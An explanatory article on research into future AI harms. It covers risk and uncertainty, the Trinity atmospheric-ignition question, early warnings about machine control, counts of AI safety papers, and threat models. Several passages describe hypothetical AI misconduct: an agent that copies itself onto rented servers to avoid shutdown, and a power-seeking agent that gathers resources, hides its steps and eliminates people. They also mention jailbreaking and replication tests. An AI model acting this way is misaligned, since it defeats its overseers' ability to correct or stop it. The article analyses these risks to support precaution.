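# Research on the future harms of AI, and how it supports precaution

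## What does it mean to study a harm that has not happened?

Research on the future harms of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of prospective harms, meaning damage that AI systems could do to people but have not yet done, or have not yet done at the scale researchers fear. These harms include lost jobs, fraud, new weapons and loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. The researchers include computer scientists, economists, philosophers, forecasters and safety teams at the companies that build the systems. Because researchers cannot measure an event that has not occurred, they collect expert judgements, write out possible futures and test present systems for early signs of harm. The field has grown fast since about 2019, though the worry about control is nearly as old as the computer.

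An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. A computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs score well on examples or tasks that the developers chose. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) defines agents as systems that perceive and act in some environment. The AI agents that companies now sell are mostly models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out many steps of a task without a person approving each one.

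Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. It follows the instruction exactly, but the floor stays dirty because the owner wanted a clean floor and asked for something slightly different.

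### Hazard, harm, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is anything that could cause damage, a harm is the damage itself, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes, but it has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills all four people in the car. The gap in the bridge is the hazard, and the four deaths would be the harm. One common way to express the risk is as an expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. Here that is 0.01 × 4, or 0.04 deaths per jump.

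The same calculation gives odd results when the damage is enormous. Suppose releasing an AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss would be 8,000 deaths, which Häggström thinks any decision-maker must take very seriously. But he does not base a verdict on that figure alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether it is sound to multiply a tiny probability by a huge loss.

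A second difficulty, and the larger one for AI, is that the probability of harm may be unknown or disputed. The taxi passenger knows the chance is 1% because it is given in the story. Economists, following Frank Knight's work of the 1920s, reserve the strict sense of "risk" for cases like this, where people know the probabilities, as they do with dice or (roughly) with car accidents. When the probabilities are unknown or disputed, they speak of uncertainty. Häggström says that no reliable estimates exist for the release of a new AI model. He puts the present danger of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, but grants that others can contest this. His number expresses one person's degree of belief. Such numbers can be useful, and some are better reasoned than others, but they do not turn uncertainty into the kind of risk an insurer could price.

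### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

People who write about the future of AI make quite different kinds of statement that readers often confuse. For example, writers can make several kinds of statement about one possible event, in which an AI agent copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control.

A forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a given date, usually with a probability attached. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance (an invented figure) that by the end of 2028 an AI agent will copy itself onto outside servers and run there for a week. The event and the date are definite enough that somebody can check on 1 January 2029 whether it happened, and checking enough such forecasts shows how good the forecaster is.

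A scenario describes a course of events. For example, a company gives an agent the job of keeping its servers running. The agent has the password to some rented machines, and its instructions make no exception for its own shutdown. It therefore treats being shut down as an outage and prevents it by starting a spare copy of itself on those machines, which the staff notice three weeks later. The writer need not think this story likely, and each added detail makes it less probable, since more things have to happen exactly as written. But the details show where a person could have stepped in, for example by withholding the password or by checking the machines during those three weeks. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a long scenario of this kind, and Häggström cites it as a concrete picture of how things might go wrong within this decade.

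Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, including through forecasts and scenarios, in order to act better now. People running a foresight exercise on the runaway agent might gather several forecasts and write half a dozen scenarios, some in which the agent finds a password and some in which an employee helps it. They would then look for a step worth taking today in most of those scenarios, perhaps logging every new machine that an agent starts. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends this approach, in which people explore several paths that AI development could take, particularly over the next 5 to 15 years, and look for actions that would do good across a range of them.

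The Cambridge researchers also give an example in which the harm came first. People widely recognised bias in algorithms after well-publicised failures, including racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. Someone who repairs such software is preventing more of a harm that has already been proven. Precaution is action to prevent or limit a harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. A developer who takes server passwords away from its agents, when no agent has ever misused one, is taking a precaution. If an agent had copied itself the month before, the same step would be ordinary prevention. The difference is in how strong the evidence of harm is, and the precautionary principle is the family of rules about what to do when that evidence is incomplete.

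### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, physicists had to consider an extreme harm that had not happened. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Edward Teller asked, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air around them until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that both men wanted further experiments to confirm that no such runaway reaction would happen.

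Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of ignition was very low. But no one had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so according to Wiescher and Langanke, the physicists could not call ignition impossible. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

The fullest surviving version of the argument is a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the following year. For the fire to spread, each newly heated patch of air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. Let *G* be the rate at which fusion produces energy at a given temperature, and *L* the rate at which energy is lost. The chain reaction can sustain itself only where the ratio *L*/*G*, which the physicists called the safety factor, is below 1.

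To estimate *G*, they needed the fusion rate, which nobody had measured, so they based it on the geometrical size of the nucleus. In the more pessimistic of two versions, they kept the rate constant even at low energies, where quantum theory predicts that it drops steeply. To estimate *L*, they considered the X-rays that electrons in the hot air give off. Cool air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of sustaining the reaction. They found that *L* exceeded *G* at every temperature they examined.

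The margin did shrink as the temperature rose. Only bombs far larger than any then planned could reach dangerous temperatures, and even then the three physicists expected the reaction to die out because electrons would lose more energy as light. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

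The participants' memories differ on how sure they were on the day of the Trinity test that it would not cause a catastrophe. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea that it might nonsense and said the matter had been absolutely clear before the test. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he had said in 1982 that he did not believe it from the first minute. But the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance whatever. Buck's figure is second-hand, so it is best not to rely on it.

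The laws of physics had fixed whether the atmosphere could burn long before 1942, so any probability of ignition could only describe how much the physicists knew, including the chance that they had made a mistake in the calculation. Better knowledge could therefore lower that probability. In the early 1950s, as Wiescher and Langanke relate, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates, which turned out lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Until then, the question had come up repeatedly, with bigger bombs, underwater tests and the hydrogen bomb, because each reduced the estimated safety margin.

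Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI examined whether the model could "autonomously replicate and gather resources", two abilities that figure in many accounts of how AI could escape control. It concluded that the model probably could not yet do this, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this wording eerily close to that of the physicists, and in both cases the people in charge went ahead. He mistakenly places the 1946 report before the 1945 test. In July 1945 the project had Bethe's estimate and other wartime calculations. His comparison still holds, because the experimental data were missing then too.

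The comparison holds less well for the method. The physicists had one mechanism to examine and could compare energy gains with losses across the whole range of temperatures, making the more dangerous assumption wherever they had to guess. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what a trained model can do, so it had to infer this from tests of the model itself. GPT-4 was the easier case in another respect, because ignition would have been total and immediate, whereas a model that replicates poorly, on a few machines, leaves people time to respond.

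### Where the worry about control began

Samuel Butler explored the concern that machines might escape human control in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Turing (1951), one of the first computer scientists to raise it, referred to Butler's book in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He suggested that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and said that at some stage we would have to expect them to take control. He made this only as a remark and did not explain the steps that would lead there.

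Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a checkers program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The program learned as it played, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener drew two separate worries from this.

The first is about speed. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but understand it too late. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because they send back no sense of where his limbs are. An off switch is little help if the operators don't learn in time that they need it. This is an early description of loss of control, and it applies even if the machine is faster than its operators but no cleverer.

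Wiener also worried that we might give a machine a purpose we don't really want, a failure researchers now call misalignment. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped it. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Friends of his expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such predictions himself.

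The British statistician I. J. Good added an argument about what happens once machines can design machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet he opened the paper by saying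 that human survival depended on building the machine early.

These were arguments by individuals, and for decades they gave working engineers little to do. An open letter of January 2015 tried to change that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to humanity, drafted it around a conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed. Russell and colleagues wrote the research agenda that went with it. Much of the agenda concerns matters close at hand, such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the legal liability of self-driving cars. For the reliability of AI systems they sorted the problems under four headings:

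| Area | What researchers would work on |
|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system meets its formal specification |
| Validity | Making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway |
| Security | Preventing outsiders from manipulating the system |
| Control | Keeping meaningful human control after the system starts to operate |

Wiener's bottle factory would come under validity, and his belated off switch under control.

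Russell and colleagues then turned to systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of this, but argued that few could confidently call it negligible. They cited Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They asked only for a modest investment in research, which they compared with insuring a house that will probably never burn down. Their list includes a problem that Good's machine would pose, which is how to verify a system that modifies itself, possibly many times in succession. The usual tools are limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which prevents a formal system from being used in any straightforward way to establish the reliability of another as powerful as itself.

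## How much has research on future AI harms grown, and why?

Few researchers took up the open letter's request at first. In 2019, four years after the letter, three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted a total of nine papers on AI safety, defined as work on misalignment and the dangers of frontier models. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 such papers, with NeurIPS 2026 not yet counted. These figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019.

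| Year | Papers on AI safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Part of this rise comes from the growth of AI research as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. But safety research grew much faster. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 111-fold, while all accepted papers rose 4.4-fold. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 40 of them in 2026.

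The 111-fold figure is so high largely because the count starts from very few papers in 2019. If the count missed five papers that year, the true rise would be 71-fold. Starting from 2022, when there were 48 safety papers, gives a more reliable comparison. From then to 2026, the number of safety papers rose about 21-fold, while the number of all papers rose 2.4-fold. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers went from 101 to 370 while the conferences as a whole grew by about a third.

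### How a language model sorted the papers

A language model, the kind of AI model that produces text and runs chatbots, sorted the 55,794 papers into four classes using only their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. The people who made the count revised their instructions to the model until the sorting fitted their criteria, and they published the reasoning it gave for each paper so that others can look for mistakes. Their summary of the results doesn't include how often the model agreed with human readers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, which used language models to examine how well papers document their experiments, did check its method against papers that people had labelled.

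A paper on stopping a chatbot from inventing facts could reasonably go under safety or reliability, and if the model classifies such papers the same way every year, its choice affects the total but not the trend. A change in how authors write is a bigger problem. Authors use the abstract to explain why their work matters, and as safety became a respected reason, more of them had cause to mention it. According to *You should go to ML conferences*, a short online essay, safety concerns are part of the stated motivation for hundreds of conference papers. A model given only the abstract cannot determine whether the rest of the paper has much to do with safety.

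Older papers, by contrast, may be undercounted if they used other names for the same questions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The reviewers found 112 studies through a database search but had to add seven more by hand, several because those studies used older terms. If the language model also missed early papers that used older terms, the count exaggerates the rise.

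A second count gives almost the same result. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the three-conference count. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the two counts could share a bias. About 59% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, and Silva also used a language model and a similar definition of safety. It is fairly certain that safety went from under 1% of papers to 6% or more, but the exact multiple is much less certain.

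### What the new papers are about

The largest subfield is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Safeguards have 199, and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, has 164. These six subfields make up 89% of the total.

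Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would be harmful if misused or done unprompted, account for 55 papers. Strategy and forecasting account for 8, or about one safety paper in 300, so hardly any of these papers offer forecasts or scenarios. Most examine or repair existing models, and a future harm is at most the reason for the work. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers measured their results with automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. An interpretability paper might one day help someone catch a deceptive model, or it might equally come from curiosity about how the model does arithmetic, and the count does not separate the two.

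Counting all 2,328 papers as research on future harms therefore overestimates the field, but counting only the eight forecasting papers underestimates it, because people who write forecasts and scenarios mostly publish outside machine-learning conferences. These conferences favour new methods and experiments, and a scenario usually contains neither. Kokotajlo and colleagues put *AI 2027* on its own website, and OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4 in a company report. Others use preprints (papers posted online before peer review), workshops, blogs or the reports of research institutes.

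Some of this work also appears in journals. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, found 12 articles in *Philosophical Studies* and 10 in *AI and Society*, compared with 17 papers in the proceedings of NeurIPS. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also lists three specialised conferences: AIES (AI, ethics and society), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning).

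### Why other counts give other totals

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of researchers at Georgetown University, gives far larger estimates. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors and says these are 21% of the world's output, which implies a total of about 56,000.

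The main reason is the broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few bad side effects, such as a paper on racial bias in credit scoring or one on a camera system that fails in fog. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that the Georgetown researchers chose this breadth on purpose, when people in the field disagreed about whether AI safety should extend beyond threats to human existence.

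Yet this broad definition leaves out much of the most forward-looking work. ETO excludes polls of AI researchers, research agendas and studies of indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify. The research agenda that Russell and colleagues wrote to go with the open letter therefore does not count as AI safety research.

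ETO's sorting is also approximate. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, to imitate their judgements. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. ETO then used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, and used that set to train the program that did the final sorting. ETO warns that the program includes some irrelevant articles, and calls its totals estimates.

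Azmi and colleagues ran a simpler search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025, including 31 from 2019, 86 from 2023 and 198 from 2024. They describe the 608 as the most cited, so the search may have found more. The three machine-learning conferences had 370 safety papers in 2024, nearly twice the 198 analysed from all of Scopus, probably because researchers writing about the inner workings of a model often don't need the phrase "AI safety".

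A fourth method follows citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out those that were clearly about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. It leans towards the topics of the first 350 and misses most work that is not on the main preprint server.

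| Count | What qualifies as AI safety | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | Misalignment and frontier-model dangers, judged from the abstract | 2,328 (2019–2026) | 111-fold |
| Silva | Much the same, at ten conferences | 2,182 (2020–2025) | Share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% |
| ETO | Anything that makes AI work as intended with few side effects | About 45,000 (2018–2023) | 4.1-fold |
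| Azmi and colleagues | Use of the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 (1995–June 2025) | 6.4-fold from 2019 to 2024 |

Growth is steepest under narrow definitions of safety research. Broad definitions include work on robustness and bias, which was already large in 2019, whereas conference work on misalignment started from almost nothing. Between 2019 and 2024, American safety research, broadly defined, grew by 66%, while all American AI research grew by 35%, according to ETO. Safety's share of American AI research therefore rose by only about a quarter. In China, where safety research grew by 365% and all AI research by 119%, the share roughly doubled. Both increases are far smaller than the 25-fold rise in share at the three conferences. ETO estimated in both of its analyses that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide.

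By one person's estimates, the full-time staff of AI safety organisations grew from 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with 600 doing technical research and 500 working on policy, advocacy and similar things. That is less than a threefold rise, in a period when safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold.

The estimate covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers who study the same problems without using the label. It also includes some people who mostly do other work. One university centre is listed with 25 staff, but an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Fewer than 40 of the 1,100 work at the listed groups that specialise in forecasts and scenarios, such as Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

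### What made it grow?

Every explanation of the growth is an inference, because these counts measure how many papers or people there were and when, not why researchers took up the subject.

ETO found that safety research, broadly defined, grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, so nothing that happened in 2023 can have started the growth. But growth sped up soon afterwards. Safety's share at the three conferences rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, then nearly tripled in a year. The review of safety cases shows a similar pattern, with modest growth from 2021 to 2023 and a sharp increase from 2024.

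Several events that may have contributed to the growth happened within about a year, which makes it hard to identify a single cause. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models and study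 their dangers.

The institutes came too late to prompt the rise in papers at ICLR 2024, since submissions were due by the end of September 2023, before either institute existed. They may well have sustained the rise later, though nobody has measured how many papers exist because of them. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, has about 75 staff by the 2025 estimate, which makes it one of the largest employers on the list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that such institutes have spread to more countries.

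Dedicated money is easier to trace, since authors usually thank their funders. The three-conference count included a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Together, the three funders are thanked in at most 6% of the papers. These figures count acknowledgements, so they cannot show how much any funder spent.

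In the same search, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a tie to one of the listed organisations, either because an author worked there or because the organisation had paid for the research. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had such a tie. The share fell from more than half to 16%, even though the number of papers with ties rose 30-fold. About 85% of the extra papers in 2026 had no visible tie to these organisations. The search probably missed around a tenth of the ties, which would change these figures only slightly.

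This is a problem for any claim that a few rich funders created the field with their money. Silva argues more carefully that AI safety used political and monetary influence to draw attention away from harms people already suffer, particularly racism against Black people. Silva quotes Hinton, who said in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The figures in *Whose Safety?* show safety overtaking ethics at the ten conferences, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, but the figures do not show that money or politics was the reason. Influence can still work without a grant. Silva points out that AI companies' safety policies affect which tests people build, and that those tests affect which research can find funding and a publisher. A student who uses such a test would be counted as having no ties.

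The warnings of 2023 could have worked in the same indirect way. A doctoral student might choose to work on AI safety because Hinton took it seriously, but never mention this in a paper's acknowledgements. The timing is consistent with this, since researchers who changed direction in the spring of 2023 could have had papers ready for the conferences of 2024. But it is equally consistent with researchers having changed direction because of ChatGPT's release.

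Harm from real systems is another possible cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Some of that increase may reflect more press attention, because the database relies on submitted reports, many of them by journalists. If these incidents were driving the research, one would expect researchers to study the settings where they happen, but on the whole they don't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes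 matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. Researchers submitted the papers in the three-conference count before the more dramatic incidents of mid-2026.

A more plausible influence is that researchers can easily reproduce some AI failures themselves, which makes those failures good research topics. For example, users discovered that they could persuade chatbots to give forbidden answers, which is known as jailbreaking. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes a benchmark on which every model tested became less safe under such attacks. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards, the three subfields closest to jailbreaking, account for a third of all the safety papers.

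The explanation that fits the evidence best is that AI itself improved and gave many more people something to study. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also finds growth since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) is part of the cause, which is reasonable but which the review did not test. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on large language models grew by 886%, or about tenfold, between 2019 and 2024. If safety papers at the three conferences had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from nine to about 90 in 2024, instead of 370. The comparison is crude, since ETO counts articles of every kind and nine papers is a small base, but it suggests that the boom in language models explains a good part of the rise, though not all of it.

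It would also explain why most of the newcomers have no tie to safety organisations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggests that most papers in its database come from academics who want interesting, publishable problems, which language models supply in huge numbers, and that few of the papers make a catastrophe less likely. This is one reader's impression, and a harsh one. Strauss and colleagues see a commercial motive in the companies, whose research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some respects and also easier to sell, so a company may produce safety papers even if no one there has thought much about the distant future. To find out how much the warnings added to these motives, someone would have to ask the researchers why they chose the subject.

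## How might AI go too far or escape human control?

The researchers who look furthest ahead hope to prevent an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a world where AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives. Many people would call that a disaster too, so researchers who disagree about how likely catastrophe is may have different outcomes in mind.

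A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares building one to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to guard against, without claiming that any will happen. Writing out the steps lets critics see which assumption they reject and shows where somebody could intervene. In the three threat models below, power ends up with an AI system, with nobody in particular, or with a few people.

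### A misaligned system gains power

Suppose a company gives a very capable AI agent a harmless goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the example of making as many paperclips as possible. Another example, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses both to explain two claims behind this threat model. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have goals that people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, the paperclip maker and the theorem prover both need computers and electricity, and neither can finish its task if somebody switches it off.

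The harm would then come about roughly like this:

1. A developer trains an agent that plans far ahead, and its goal differs slightly from what the developer intended.
2. The agent works out that more computers, money or access would help it, and that people might shut it down or change its goal.
3. It acquires some of these resources and hides the steps that people would object to.
4. It uses what it has to acquire more, until people can no longer stop it.
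5. It takes land, energy or materials that people need to live, or it gets rid of people because they might interfere.

To escape human control, an AI agent would need a goal so open-ended that more power always helps, the ability to outmanoeuvre the people watching it, and access to important systems such as factories or power grids. It would not need to be much cleverer than a person. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities control large parts of the economy and many weapons, and could win a conflict by numbers alone.

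People have the best chance of intervening before the agent has acquired many resources. They can test which goals it actually pursues, keep it away from money and outside servers, and make sure they can shut it down. Each resource the agent gains makes the next intervention harder. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with nature, where a growing population of predators runs short of prey and shrinks again.

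Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the second step. He argues that intelligence does not bring a drive for self-preservation. Animals have that drive because evolution favoured those that stayed alive, he says, and engineers do not need to build it into machines. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Cappelen and colleagues cite, goes further and asks why an intelligent agent must have desires at all.

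This threat model does not depend on AI fearing death, which LeCun is right to say intelligence alone would not produce. The agent in the earlier scenario had no wish to live and copied itself onto rented machines only to keep its servers running. Cappelen and colleagues add that the major AI companies are trying to build workers that pursue long-term goals for an employer, often at the expense of rival firms. If engineers happened to build a system with no interest in human affairs, they would keep working until they had a more useful one.

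This answer is weaker for agents with modest goals. An agent that has to book a flight by noon gains almost nothing from controlling a data centre. Bales adopts the working assumption that insatiable agents will not appear in the coming decades. He suggests that current training methods may produce agents with limited aims, or that customers may prefer such agents because they are more predictable. If he is right, this threat model does not apply in those decades, though the other two do not depend on insatiable agents.

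### People hand over decisions until they cannot take them back

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. For example, a café sells coffee to a customer because she has money, and she has money because an employer needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century.

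Gradual disempowerment would begin with ordinary business decisions. A firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system is quicker and cheaper than the staff. Its rivals do the same to avoid losing customers. Checking every choice the system makes slows a firm down, so firms that check less do better. Young people see little point in training for work that a machine will soon do, and firms stop training them, so fewer people could take the work back.

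As wages fall, people can buy less, and employers have less to fear from strikes. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, so they have less reason to give citizens a say. The companies spend some of their new wealth on influencing the voters and lawmakers who might have slowed these changes.

In the milder of two outcomes that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but no longer decide what the economy produces. In the harsher one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford the basics. Either could happen even if no AI system deceived anybody or sought power, and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

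The process can run to its end only if AI replaces people in nearly all mental work, which the calculator did not do because somebody still had to decide what to calculate. Competition must also punish those who hold back, and losses in the economy, politics and culture must reinforce one another. The threat model also assumes that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. This is open to doubt, since many countries pay for the care of people who will never work again. But those people or their relatives vote, and taxes on other people's work cover much of the cost, so it is unclear how far this example applies.

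People could intervene at almost any point, but they have the most bargaining power early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the route from widespread AI use to people being unable to afford to live. It places much of the remedy later on, with governments managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

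Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He argues that they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would hold it back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

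Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail, arguing that firms and governments that refuse to hand over decisions lose out to those that agree. But that explanation only works if competitors remain free to ignore the resistance. A law that binds every firm in a large market removes most of the advantage of handing over decisions, at least within that market. The real disagreement is about whether people would pass such laws in time, and past technologies give only loose guidance because none of them replaced so much human work. Jedlička expects major social conflict, which he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off, and he does not promise that resistance would end well either.

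### A small group escapes the checks on its own power

Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power running, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the regimes that seized property and committed genocide relied on people. That dependence gave people some influence, and it eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A group that could run an army and a civil service with AI would no longer depend on people in this way.

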